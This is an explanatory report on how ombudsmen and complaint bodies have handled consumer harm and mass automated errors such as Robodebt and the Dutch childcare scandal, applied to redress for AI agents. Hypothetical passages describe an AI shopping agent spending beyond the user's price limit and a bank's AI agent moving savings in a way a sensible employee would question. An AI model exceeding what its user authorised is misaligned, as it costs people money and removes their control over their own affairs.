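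These rules could help or hurt a customer. In a trial programme for agent purchases, Visa uses a passkey, a secure login stored on a device, to link each payment to a verified user and "their explicit instruction". If the recorded instruction was "eggs, under $15" and the agent spent $31, the customer has excellent evidence. If it was only "get me some eggs", a seller could use the record to argue that the customer approved the purchase. Under the rule on responsibility, a bank could refuse even the customer who set a price limit. The published rules leave this open, so banks and card networks will have to settle it through disputes.

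Some products currently avoid unwanted purchases by asking the user first. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in the US on 13 November 2026, and users approve every payment with a check such as a face scan. But Chargeflow notes that OpenAI also plans to offer purchases approved in advance. Once it does, an agent could again buy something its user did not want.

British law protects customers somewhat better. The bank normally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. It is still unclear when a purchase by an agent goes beyond what the customer agreed to. The Treasury consulted on this until 6 October 2026 but had not published its response by mid-November.

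If Dana's bank refused to help, she could go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which could order the bank to pay. She has no such right against the job-search company, because the law does not require companies like it to belong to an ombudsman scheme.

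## Which industry ombudsmen have worked, and why?

An ombudsman scheme for companies like Dana's would help her only if it worked. Banks, insurers and phone companies have had to belong to such schemes for years, so there is a long record of how well they work.

A scheme that works reaches the people who need it, closes their cases in a reasonable time and gets firms to comply. Its remedies are large enough to repair the harm, and both sides think the process is fair, even when they lose. If a complaint exposes a fault that has harmed other customers, the scheme makes sure the firm puts things right for those customers too. These aims can conflict. An ombudsman will be slow if they investigate every £30 complaint thoroughly, but may miss the fault behind a complaint if they rush.

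Complaint totals are a poor guide to an ombudsman's success, because a rise may mean more people have found the scheme or that firms are behaving worse. The uphold rate, the share of decided complaints in which the ombudsman finds for the complainant, is just as hard to interpret. If firms learn from past decisions and settle the strong complaints themselves, the ombudsman is left with the weak ones and the rate falls.

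### How a case reaches a decision, and who pays

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service received 316,675 enquiries and opened 214,872 cases in the year to March 2026, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026). Staff open a case once the firm has had its chance to respond and the complaint looks like one they can handle. An investigator then collects evidence from both sides and proposes an outcome, and most cases end at this stage. If either side disagrees, an ombudsman reviews the case and makes a final decision. The decision legally binds the firm if the customer accepts it, but the customer can instead reject it and go to court.

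Customers pay nothing to use the service. Financial firms fund it through an annual levy and case fees. Each firm gets a few free cases a year, then owes several hundred pounds per case, even when it wins. The fee gives customers with small claims some bargaining power. If Dana's job-search company owed a similar fee for each £30 complaint, it would save money by refunding her on the first day. Firms object, reasonably, that the fee also pushes them to pay weak claims. The service plans to consult on fees that depend on how far a case goes.

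Investigating complaints individually is an expensive way to return small sums. The service spent an average of £1,174 per resolved case in 2025/26, up from £1,029 the year before. If all 200,000 of Dana's fellow customers complained separately, handling their cases at that average would cost about £235 million to recover £6 million. Simple billing complaints would cost less than the average, but even at a tenth of it, the investigations would cost more than the refunds.

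### Queues and claims firms in Britain

The service resolved 46% of complaints within three months and 77% within six. It counts from when it opens the case, so these figures leave out the eight weeks the firm may already have taken. They also leave out complaints about commission on car loans, many of which the service could not decide while courts and regulators worked out the law. It is unclear whether the six-month figure improved on the previous year's, which the annual report gives as 72% in one place and 83% in another.

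At the end of March 2026 it had 157,990 unresolved cases, about eight months' work at its recent pace. It could not move forward with 92,956 of them, most of which concerned car loan commission. The rest of the backlog had shrunk by 16% over the year, and the number of cases in it that were more than a year old had fallen from 4,698 to 1,883. It resolved almost 46,000 fewer cases in the year than the 270,000 it had hoped to.

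The Financial Ombudsman Service planned to resolve 266,500 cases in 2026/27 and expected 199,000 new ones, which would cut its backlog by more than a third. But it received 53,600 new cases between April and June, according to its *Financial Ombudsman received 53,600 cases first quarter 2026/27* (2026). That is about 8% more than a quarter of the year's forecast.

Part of the strain came from professional representatives, such as claims management companies, which pursue complaints for customers and usually keep a share of any compensation. They brought about 153,000 cases in 2024/25, half of the total. Most of that year's 71,682 complaints about irresponsible lending came from them, and almost half of those complaints were later withdrawn or abandoned. Representatives that pay nothing to complain can submit thousands of cases without checking them, while the firms they complain about face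 a fee for each.

In April 2025 the service began charging representatives, but not customers who complain for themselves. The number of represented cases fell to about 51,000. The share of all complaints that people withdrew or abandoned fell from 35% to 18%, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* (2026).

The charge probably discouraged weak claims, but it was not the only change. A month earlier, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, had announced plans for a compensation scheme for car loans, which gave people a reason to wait. Represented cases fell by about 100,000, while the annual report's detailed figures imply that direct complaints rose by only about 10,000, so most of the missing complainants did not complain on their own instead. Some of them had no case, but nobody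 has counted how many may have had a good one and never complained.

The service upheld 30% of complaints in 2025/26, down from 34% the year before. It expects the rate to vary with the types of case it handles, so the drop alone is not evidence that it has become less generous to complainants.

### One complaint, six million refunds

Australia's equivalent, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), has been better at helping people who never complained. In 2018 it replaced three older bodies as the external complaints scheme that the country's financial firms must join. Complaining is free, and firms must obey any decision the customer accepts. AFCA received a record 119,949 complaints in the year to June 2026, up more than 19%, according to SMS Magazine's *AFCA complaints hit new record* (2026). AFCA links the rise to the cost of living.

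AFCA has a legal duty to look for systemic issues, which are faults that affect many people and come to light through one or more individual complaints. When its staff suspect one, they ask the firm how far the fault extends, what caused it and how the firm will fix it for everyone affected. An ordinary complainant would find it very hard to get answers to those questions. AFCA must report confirmed systemic issues to a regulator, which can take action against the firm.

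AFCA's *Systemic Issues Insights Report* describes one such case, involving vulnerable customers who had appointed financial counsellors to deal with a firm on their behalf. After AFCA raised the issue, the firm reviewed its whole process to find where it was failing, then changed its controls and trained its staff so that other customers would not have the same problem.

AFCA identified more than 1,500 potential systemic issues in 2023–24 and reported 97 to federal regulators, according to its *2023-24 Annual Review now available*. In an earlier year, it identified 993 potential issues, reported 67, resolved 46 with the firms and obtained A$18.3 million in refunds. AFCA therefore doesn't report most of the potential issues it identifies, presumably because many turn out to be isolated mistakes.

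AFCA's work on systemic issues has returned more than A$398 million to over 6 million people since 2018, according to Insurance Business' *Record AFCA complaints mask a worse story in insurer compliance data* (2026). That averages about A$66 each, and hardly any of them would have gone to an ombudsman over that amount. AFCA handled roughly 690,000 complaints in the same period, so nearly nine people received money through this work for every complaint.

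These totals are AFCA's own and may count some people more than once. They do not show how much people had lost or how many of the firms would have paid anyway. Even so, they are the best evidence from any of these schemes that an ombudsman can repair diffuse harm. If Dana's job-search company had to answer to a body like AFCA, one complaint about £30 could get all 200,000 customers their money back. But someone would have to complain, and a member of staff would have to suspect that other customers were affected too.

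The British service focuses more on individual cases than AFCA does, and its annual report has no equivalent of AFCA's figure for refunds to people who never complained. In 2025/26 the service made 26 formal referrals to the FCA about firms' conduct, 18 about firms that customers had complained about and eight about claims management companies. Those 18 are not directly comparable with AFCA's 97 because the two countries have different rules on what to report. The British service also shares complaint data with the FCA informally.

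A binding decision does little for customers if the firm can't pay. Consumers and small businesses obtained a record A$643 million through the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) in 2025, but complaints also rose because of large collapses among financial advice companies (AFCA, 2026). Since 2024, an Australian compensation scheme of last resort has paid up to A$150,000 to some customers of failed financial firms. A young company selling an AI agent could also fail, and its customers would have no such fund.

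### Sending the complaint back to the firm

The Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman, which covers phone and internet companies in Australia, handles most complaints more cheaply by first passing them to the company, which gets another chance to solve the problem. Customers who are still unhappy can return, and the ombudsman then takes a more active part. Companies must belong to the scheme and obey its decisions, and customers pay nothing.

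The Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025-26* records 162,885 calls and online enquiries and 53,834 complaints. After the first referral, 14,953 people came back. If their complaints were all among those 53,834, about 72% of complainants did not need to return, or chose not to.

The obvious explanation is that companies take a complaint more seriously when it comes from the ombudsman, because it could end in an order to pay. It also helps that the ombudsman passes on the complaint, so the customer doesn't have to find the right department and start again. By contrast, people who went too early to the Legal Ombudsman in England had to go back to their lawyers themselves.

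But some of the 72% may have given up. Someone who has already argued with a phone company for a month may drop the complaint on hearing that it is going back there. The number of people who returned fell by 8.1% in 2025–26, which the ombudsman presents as fewer unresolved complaints. Total complaints fell by 6.5%, so most of the drop in returns would have happened even if companies had become no better at solving problems. A short survey of those who never returned would show how many had got what they wanted.

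### Can an ombudsman work without binding powers?

Sweden's consumer disputes board (ARN) can only recommend a remedy, but most firms comply. It is a government agency, free to both sides, and can examine a complaint without the firm's agreement. The consumer magazine *Råd & Rön* names firms that refuse to pay.

Publicity works best on a company that expects to serve the same customers for years. A furniture chain with shops across Sweden has more to lose from appearing on a blacklist than a foreign app developer that is little known there and can relaunch under another name. The board also sets minimum values for claims, so it might turn away Dana's £30 loss. She would have to take her injury claim to court.

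| Scheme | Must firms take part? | Do decisions bind the firm? | Cost to the complainant | If the firm refuses to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Ombudsman Service, UK | Yes | Yes, if the customer accepts | Free | The customer can enforce the decision in court |
| Australian Financial Complaints Authority | Yes | Yes, if the customer accepts | Free | AFCA reports the firm to the regulator |
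| Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman, Australia | Yes | Yes, if the customer accepts | Free | The ombudsman can refer the firm to the regulator |
| Consumer disputes board, Sweden | Firms do not join, and the board can decide without their consent | No | Free | Bad publicity, or a claim in court |
| UK schemes for car repairs and home improvements | No | Only members, and only under the scheme's rules | Usually free | Often only expulsion from the scheme |

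### What happens when firms can leave

Britain has both compulsory and voluntary schemes, which makes it useful for comparing them. Every regulated bank must be covered by the Financial Ombudsman Service, but a garage or kitchen fitter can decide whether to join a scheme. In government research from 2018, 70% of people who had gone to court without trying an ombudsman or mediation said the trader had refused to take part. Which?'s *Strengthening ADR frameworks* (2025) cites this figure and argues for a single compulsory ombudsman in aviation, home improvements, motoring and veterinary care.

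Air travel is the clearest example of the problem with letting companies opt out of a complaints scheme. In 2018 passengers whose Ryanair flights were cancelled because of staff strikes claimed compensation through a scheme called AviationADR. Ryanair argued that the strikes were "extraordinary circumstances", for which airlines don't have to pay. The UK's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, disagreed. Ryanair left the scheme after it ruled against the airline in a number of cases. Other airlines had also opted out, which left around 20% of UK air passengers without a scheme.

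A firm that thinks an ombudsman has misread the law should be able to ask a court to decide. Ryanair's dispute did reach court, and in 2022 the Court of Appeal ruled that the passengers were entitled to compensation. But because Ryanair had left the scheme, its passengers had to wait for that ruling or sue on their own. Under a compulsory scheme, an airline could have challenged the ombudsman's decision in court while its customers could still have their complaints decided for free.

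Where several schemes compete for members, a firm can switch to one that is cheaper or that it expects to be more lenient. Which? presents this as a risk but gives no figures for how often it happens. Some voluntary schemes also charge the customer. Which? gives the example of a scheme for airline passengers run by the Centre for Effective Dispute Resolution.

Customers may not be told about a scheme even when companies have to join one. Phone companies in Britain must belong to a scheme but can choose which one, and Ofcom, their regulator, found that as few as 19% of customers in some groups were told about it. Ofcom has kept competing schemes, set stricter standards for them, and cut the wait before a customer can go to one from eight weeks to six.

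A single place to complain also achieves little if firms can ignore it. The European Union ran an online platform that sent disputes about internet purchases to approved schemes across Europe. Every online trader had to link to the platform, but using it was optional and few traders did. The EU has since closed the platform.

Which? is a campaigning organisation, and its paper gives little attention to the costs of its proposals. A sole trader who fits three kitchens a year would have to pay for the scheme, and would pass some of the cost on to customers. The government seems to accept the paper's case for some industries. It has said it intends to make airlines join a scheme for delays and cancellations, and a new water ombudsman will have legal powers to enforce its decisions.

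### Do both sides think it is fair?

An ombudsman disappoints somebody in almost every case, so people have to be able to lose and still accept the result. Researchers call this procedural justice, meaning a person's sense that the process treated them properly, whoever won. In a 2018 study, Ben Bradford and Naomi Creutzfeldt asked users of financial ombudsmen in Germany and the UK how fair they thought the process was. The consumer group Which? concludes from the study that people have more confidence in a scheme when they understand how it makes decisions.

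People who expect an ombudsman to take the consumer's side will be disappointed by a neutral investigator, and may see ordinary questions about evidence as a sign of bias. The Financial Ombudsman Service found in its surveys that customers valued clear communication and an effort to understand their case, as well as speed.

Among people who complained directly in 2025/26, 59% said they had confidence in the service, about twice the share of complaints it upheld. Some of them may have answered before knowing the result, because the service surveys people after their first enquiry, when an investigator takes the case and again when it closes. The figure therefore doesn't show how many people kept their confidence after losing. Separate figures for those people would be a much better test of fairness, since the service notes that the outcome often influences how people see the experience.

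Firms object instead to the service's power to decide what is "fair and reasonable" in each case, taking account of the law, regulators' rules and good industry practice. Critics say this has let it make rules for the whole industry, and City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul* reports accusations that it had become a "quasi-regulator". The service's chief executive also left in February 2025, after what a parliamentary committee called a "mutual collapse in confidence" with the board.

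An open-ended test can also produce inconsistent decisions, because two investigators may weigh the same facts differently. Since September 2025 caseworkers have followed a set list of questions in three areas: investment scams, irresponsible credit card lending, and claims against card companies over faulty purchases. They say the list makes them faster and more confident, but that doesn't show whether similar cases now get the same answer. The service could check this by giving one file to several investigators.

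### The reforms of August 2026

The Financial Ombudsman Service responded to these criticisms in August in *Modernising the Redress System* (2026), after 92 firms, consumer groups and others had commented on its proposals. Since 1 October its rules have stated that it judges a firm by the standards that applied when the disputed event happened. It had also proposed to stop considering good industry practice. Firms generally supported the proposals because they wanted predictable decisions. Consumer groups replied that a firm can follow the rules and still treat a vulnerable customer unfairly. The service has kept the reference to good practice for now, because Parliament is considering the same point.

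A Bill introduced in May would go further. The service would have to find that a firm had acted fairly if the firm had followed the FCA's rules as the FCA intended them. It could no longer take most complaints about events more than ten years old. It would also have to ask the FCA for its view when a rule was ambiguous or a case might affect many other people. This could help a single complaint lead to remedies for others affected, though customers might wait longer while the two bodies conferred.

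A flexible test is most valuable when a product is new and the rules were written for something else, although firms are right that they cannot obey a standard nobody has published. Suppose a bank's AI agent moved a customer's savings in a way that no rule prohibited but that any sensible employee would have questioned. Under the present test, an ombudsman could call that unfair. Under the Bill, the complaint would depend on whether one of the FCA's broader rules, such as its requirement that firms aim for good outcomes for customers, covered the case.

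The August changes also give the service more grounds for dismissing a complaint without deciding it. It can do so if a regulator, the police or a comparable scheme is already dealing with the matter, or if a court would be more suitable. In one of its examples, contractors injure a woman while working on her home under an insurance claim. The service can compensate her for financial loss, distress and inconvenience but not for pain and suffering, so it would leave the injury to a court. Dana's complaint, which combines a wrong bill, an injury and a rejected job application, would be hard to handle as a single case under similar rules.

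More than 80% of respondents supported most of the new grounds, but many attached conditions. Consumer groups feared that people would be passed between organisations with no clear route to a result, and pointed out that a police investigation may never lead to compensation. Some firms wanted certain dismissals to be compulsory. The service refused because it wants to be able to check whether the other process dealt with the complaint properly.

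So far it has seldom dismissed complaints. In 2024/25 it dismissed just over 1,000 of more than 225,000, fewer than 300 of them because another body was more suitable. A sharp rise in dismissals for that reason would suggest that the consumer groups were right to worry. It has promised to report on the new grounds after a year.

It has postponed the third change, a registration stage at which staff would check that a complaint is ready before an investigator takes it. Cases with missing information take over three weeks longer to reach a first assessment, and in about 500 cases a year staff ask for more information at least ten times. But in a YouGov survey, around a quarter of people said that earlier requests for information could make them less likely to pursue a complaint.

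The service planned to begin a trial with fraud and scam cases in October. To know whether the new stage helps, it will have to find out why people stop there. Otherwise, a form that drives away people with good complaints could appear to be a success, because investigators would have fewer abandoned cases.

### Which features made the difference?

In all three large schemes, firms must belong, customers pay nothing, each industry has one body that handles complaints, and firms must obey any decision the customer accepts. AFCA must also pursue systemic issues, a duty that matters most when losses are small. The weaker British schemes usually lack compulsory membership and often lack a reliable way to enforce decisions.

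These features may not have caused the success. Banks and phone companies are often large, need a licence or registration to stay in business, and have full-time complaints departments, so they might comply with an ombudsman fairly well even if membership were voluntary. Many builders and garages are small, and some close before they pay anyone. The strong schemes also tend to have all of these features, so comparing them with the weak ones cannot show which feature made them succeed. Sweden's consumer disputes board shows that binding decisions are not always necessary, but Sweden differs from Britain in many other ways.

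Changes within one industry would provide better evidence. If Britain makes airlines join a scheme, researchers could compare how many passengers received compensation before and after, particularly at airlines that had stayed out. Even a good result might not apply to AI agents. An airline that defies its regulator can lose its licence to fly, but most companies that sell AI agents do not need a licence. A scheme for them would need some other way to make them pay.

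## How did public ombudsmen cope with automated errors that hit thousands?

Dana's job-search agent could also have come from a government jobcentre. Industry schemes deal only with companies, so in that case her complaint would go to a public-sector ombudsman, who examines how government treats people. A government department can't leave the ombudsman's scheme the way Ryanair left its own. But like Sweden's consumer disputes board, a public ombudsman can usually only recommend a remedy.

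Many public ombudsmen can also open an investigation without waiting for a complaint. This is called an own-initiative investigation, or "own-motion" in Australia. The Australian, Dutch and EU ombudsmen have this power, but Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman does not. The power is especially useful when software makes the mistake. Staff of the European Ombudsman (2021), who handles complaints about EU institutions, pointed out that people who don't know an authority used AI can't mention it in a complaint.

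Two scandals have tested these powers on a large scale, though neither involved an AI agent. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a fixed formula to everyone. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials made the harshest decisions themselves, although the tax authority also used software to flag applications it considered risky.

### How Robodebt turned a year's pay into a debt

Australian unemployment benefit depends on what someone earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported with tax office records, which gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year. If someone did not supply fortnightly figures, the system divided the total evenly between the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

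Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefit for the other half, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Her pay for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Each fortnight on benefit | Her real earnings | Averaged earnings |
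|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, she would seem to owe A$5,850, and the department could add a 10% recovery fee. Averaging would not cause this problem for someone with the same pay all year, and it worked in some people's favour, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

Staff used to investigate about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year and could ask employers for pay records. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, reports that the department expected to do about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17. The department stopped asking employers for records and left people to find the evidence, sometimes for jobs they had held six years earlier, although the tax office told people with simple affairs to keep their records for only two years.

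### What the Australian Ombudsman found and missed

Richard Glenn was the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who examines Australia's federal government. His office received 241 complaints about these debts in the three months to January 2017. Early that year, the office opened an investigation on its own initiative, and the department paused the system while it made improvements.

The complaints showed the error clearly. Mr S, a casual security guard, confirmed his yearly income online because the figure was right. He did not realise the system would average it, and he received a bill for A$3,777. His old employer had gone out of business, so he could not get payslips. After a reassessment, he owed nothing. Ms D had her payslips but couldn't work out how to enter her fortnightly pay. She asked for a review online and got a text message at two the next morning saying the decision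 stood.

Glenn gives figures for five people whose debts fell from a total of A$16,211 to A$1,210 after the department reassessed them. He chose these cases as illustrations, so they do not show how often the system was wrong. The department did not know either, because it had never estimated how many debts were too high.

Glenn treated the problem mainly as one of poor communication and planning. He made eight recommendations, including clearer letters and more help with finding evidence. He also said he was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information the department had. That was true only in a narrow sense, because in the example above the department had the correct total for the year but wrongly used it as evidence of what she earned in a particular fortnight.

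The Ombudsman did not settle whether averaging was legal. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that it might not be. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had failed to mention this advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff. It also found that when the office did receive the advice, the explanation sent with it falsely suggested that the scheme had since changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, which it classed as corrupt conduct, but that there was not enough admissible evidence to prove a crime.

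Glenn's office also had doubts. It drafted a passage about legality but left it out, according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. The Royal Commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good" because it gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" and its supporters an answer to critics.

The department accepted all eight recommendations but continued to use averaging. In April 2019 a new Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, announced "significant progress" in carrying them out (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019). Five months later, the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaging did not comply with social security law. According to a footnote in the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission, most of the people affected were targeted after early 2017, with 681,292 reviews from then on.

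No one can know whether a blunter report would have stopped the scheme, since ministers could have ignored it. But it would have given lawyers for the people in debt a strong argument more than two years earlier.

Court action produced redress for everyone. The New Daily (2023) reports that the Federal Court ruled against the scheme in 2019 and that the government settled a collective action for A$1.2 billion in 2020. That figure includes refunds, cancelled debts and compensation. The government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or just under A$2,000 each. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

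### One Dutch lawyer's complaint

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers much of their childcare bill. In July 2014 the tax authority, the Belastingdienst, decided to stop paying it to about 232 families who used the same childminding agency. The authority's anti-fraud team suspected abuse. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("no power play but fair play"), an investigation for the Dutch National Ombudsman (van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), describes what happened next.

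The authority stopped the payments before asking the parents for evidence. When it rejected their evidence, it did not say which documents were missing or wrong. Parents could keep the benefit only if they had paid their childcare bills in full, and many could not pay them once the money stopped. The authority then used the unpaid bills to justify reclaiming what it had paid them for the first eight months of the year. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, later condemned this.

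In February 2016 a lawyer complained to the Ombudsman that the authority was taking too long to deal with seven objections from three of her clients. She mentioned that it had treated all 232 families the same way. The Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, had his staff investigate the whole group rather than just the seven late replies. They found that the authority had missed the legal deadline for 41% of the group's 390 objections, by an average of 18 months. They also concluded that its action against the families was out of all proportion to the suspected abuse.

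Van Zutphen recommended that the Belastingdienst apologise to the parents and compensate them. In its reply, *Uw rapport “Geen powerplay maar fair play”* (2017), the authority accepted most of his other recommendations. It had already stopped cutting off payments during investigations, and it promised to explain its decisions better. But it offered apologies case by case and no general compensation. Parents who thought they had suffered a loss could claim in writing. The authority also maintained that about half of the group had no right to the benefit.

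Van Zutphen had no power to order payment. The Belastingdienst's *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2018) shows that he was still asking about the apologies in April 2018. After the Council of State ruled on one family's case, he again asked the responsible minister to find a solution for the whole group, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher. In a 2019 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, one member complained that it had taken five years, six sets of parliamentary questions and reports by two ombudsmen to get an apology.

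The 232 families turned out to be a tiny fraction of those affected. Court rulings, journalists and members of parliament revealed the others, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 parents as victims.

### The price of repairing it late

Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000. The official progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026), puts the average at about €40,400. Parents can then claim for further losses, such as damage to their health.

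The programme had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and the government expected a final total of up to €11.6 billion, according to the minister's written answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Only about €1.7 billion of the €6.9 billion was core compensation. The programme also pays off debts, supports families through their local councils, runs separate schemes for children and former partners, and employs a large staff.

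The compensation scheme began with a quick check of each application, so that victims would not have to wait years for their first payment. The full assessment later recognised 14,805 parents whom the quick check had missed, about a third of all recognised victims. A fast first payment is still a good idea, as long as people whom the quick check turns down get a full assessment without having to fight for one.

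The programme has also been slow. At the end of 2025, 8,703 objections were still unanswered. Judges had set deadlines for the agency that runs the programme to make a decision 17,937 times, and the agency had missed 14,083 of them.

Parents can claim for further losses through an online form and may get an offer within a month. Or they can tell their story to an independent foundation, which takes about three times as long. Four in five choose the foundation, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). They may expect more money there, though both routes follow the same principles. Many may just want to be heard after years of dealing with an authority that didn't listen, and may not trust a form run by the state. The foundation was closing about 300 cases a month in September and needed to reach 675 a month to meet the government's target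 of making every offer by the end of 2027.

That target now looks out of reach. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the minister, Sandra Palmen, told parliament in October that each extra year would cost about €200 million. Palmen had been one of the first officials to warn about the injustice. She now wants to combine each parent's separate procedures where possible, so that staff open and close a single file, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Dana would benefit from the same approach.

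The bill could still rise because a court in The Hague, in a ruling published on 25 November, held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Three members of parliament asked the government about the ruling on 3 December (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

### Would binding powers have helped?

Many people defend limiting ombudsmen to recommendations because it preserves cooperation. They argue that a department will share documents and admit mistakes more readily if the ombudsman can't use them to order a payment. If every finding could cost the department money, its lawyers would vet each answer and appeal against each order. It is also arguably undemocratic to let an unelected official commit billions in public funds.

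Cooperation did achieve something in both countries. During Glenn's investigation, the Australian department rewrote its letters and stopped adding the recovery fee automatically in some cases. The Belastingdienst's *Reactie op uw vragen* (2018) describes talks between the Dutch authority and the Ombudsman's staff in January 2018 as "constructive". But the changes to procedure were fairly cheap, and neither government gave up the money, or its method of collecting it, at an ombudsman's request.

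Glenn thanked the department in his report for its cooperation, but the Royal Commission later found that officials had hidden the most important facts from him. An ombudsman who relies on a department's goodwill needs a way to check whether it is genuine.

In the Dutch case, the power to order compensation would probably have helped the 232 families. Paying each family €30,000 in 2017, the minimum set later, would have cost about €7 million. These payments would not have repaired the harm to everyone else, much of which had already happened, but they would have given the authority a reason to look for similar cases before more people made claims.

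The power to make binding orders would have made no difference in Australia. Glenn thought the debts were accurate, so he would have had no correction to order. His office needed the full legal advice and a court ruling on whether income averaging was lawful. The power to start an investigation was not enough either. Glenn used it within months of the full launch, but he concentrated on how people used the system and did not address its central rule.

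Orders also work only if the organisation can carry them out. The Dutch compensation agency has missed thousands of deadlines set by judges, even though judges' orders are binding. When a fault affects thousands of people, an ombudsman who can obtain documents and get a quick court ruling may be more useful than one who can award money in each case, though one who can do all of these would be better still.

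### Asking the Commission to keep people in charge

The European Ombudsman has tried to act before a similar failure occurs in Brussels. Soon after the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, she examined how the European Commission used AI to analyse public feedback, look for breaches of competition law and handle complaints. She published her suggestions in *Ombudsman makes suggestions to help ensure accountability in Commission's use of AI*.

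Many of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, so she asked the Commission to consider a voluntary code for other systems. Any AI that supports a decision should produce accurate results and allow the Commission to explain its reasons. Officials should make the decisions themselves, be trained in the errors AI makes, and be encouraged to depart from its suggestions. She also asked the Commission to consider telling people when AI had helped prepare a reply to them.

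Informing people would help most with redress, because it gives them grounds for a complaint. At the 2021 meeting, Commission officials described a case in which people had too little information. Spanish software called BOSCO had wrongly refused more than half a million eligible people a discount on their electricity bills, and outsiders could not find the fault because the Spanish government would not release the code.

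Robodebt makes human oversight less reassuring. Before the system was fully automated, staff applied the same method by hand to 100,000 cases. When one woman, Ms H, challenged a debt of A$5,875, an official checked her file and wrongly confirmed that she had worked all year. A person who checks software against the same bad rule or record will often repeat its error. The Commission can also decline any of the Ombudsman's suggestions.

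### What carries over to AI agents

In both scandals, people could get their own cases corrected while the fault went on harming others. The Australian department cut Ms D's debt but kept averaging everyone else's income. Dana's company could similarly refund her £30 and leave the agent unchanged. Whoever handles such complaints has to ask what caused the mistake and who else it affected, as Australia's financial ombudsman must.

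Investigators should also be wary of treating a fault as a communication problem. Clearer letters would have helped Mr S avoid averaging, but averaging would still have been unlawful. If thousands of customers misunderstand an agent's settings, the fault may lie in the settings themselves.

Robodebt used the same formula for everyone, so a single worked example was enough to expose the error. An AI agent may treat two similar people differently, so investigators would need its logs and repeated tests to find a pattern.

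The victims of both scandals also had some advantages. They knew which authority had taken their money, the authority had records of every victim, and a government, unlike a failed company, can still pay years later.

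## Have complaint bodies for online services worked?

Companies that run AI agents have more in common with social media platforms and online shops than with a tax authority. They may have millions of users, a head office in another country and software that answers most complaints. Several governments have set up complaint bodies for online services. One receives more than a million complaints a year, but the EU closed another because it passed on so few.

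### The EU platform that traders ignored

In 2016, the European Commission opened Online Dispute Resolution, the EU's platform for disputes about internet purchases. It was meant to be a single entry point that would accept any complaint and pass it to the right body, so that people wouldn't have to start again.

A shopper filled in a form and the platform notified the trader. If the trader agreed to use a dispute body, the platform could send the complaint there. The platform closed the case after 30 days if the trader refused or didn't reply, and most traders didn't reply. Even a trader legally required to use a dispute body could ignore the platform's request.

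The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024), which closed the EU's online dispute resolution platform, records that the platform had two to three million visitors a year. Traders agreed to use a dispute body in only 2% of complaints, so about 200 cases a year reached one. Technical maintenance cost more than €500,000 a year, or over €2,500 for each of those cases, not counting staff and translation. The platform stopped taking complaints on 20 March 2025 and closed that July.

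The site helped some people. In a survey of shoppers whose cases had closed, 20% said the problem had been solved, mostly because the trader had contacted them directly. An official message may have prompted those traders to reconsider. But only about one complainant in six answered the survey, and they may not have been typical. Their opinion of the site also depended heavily on the result. Of those whose dispute was resolved, 74% said they would use it again, compared with 10% of those whose dispute was not.

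Shoppers could have complained to a dispute body themselves, so for many the platform only added a month's wait. Under new rules that negotiators agreed in 2025, a trader must say within 20 working days, or 30 in complex cases, whether it will take part, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer rights*. It can still refuse unless another law requires it to take part. If it refuses, shoppers will at least know sooner that they need to try something else.

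### A second opinion on social media decisions

Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, lets people ask an outside body to review a platform's decision to remove their post, suspend their account or leave up something they reported. A platform cannot block a complaint by staying silent. The outside bodies don't deal with refunds, so Dana could not take her £30 dispute to one. But platforms use software to make many of the decisions Article 21 covers, so it is a useful test of whether an individual can challenge a large technology company's automated decisions.

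A regulator in the country where a dispute settlement body is based certifies it under the DSA for up to five years. According to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the body must be independent of platforms and users, have relevant expertise, and pay its members in a way that doesn't depend on who wins. Users can choose any certified body that covers their dispute and language. There were eleven by September 2026, all free to users, and platforms pay whether they win or lose, as Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) explain in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*.

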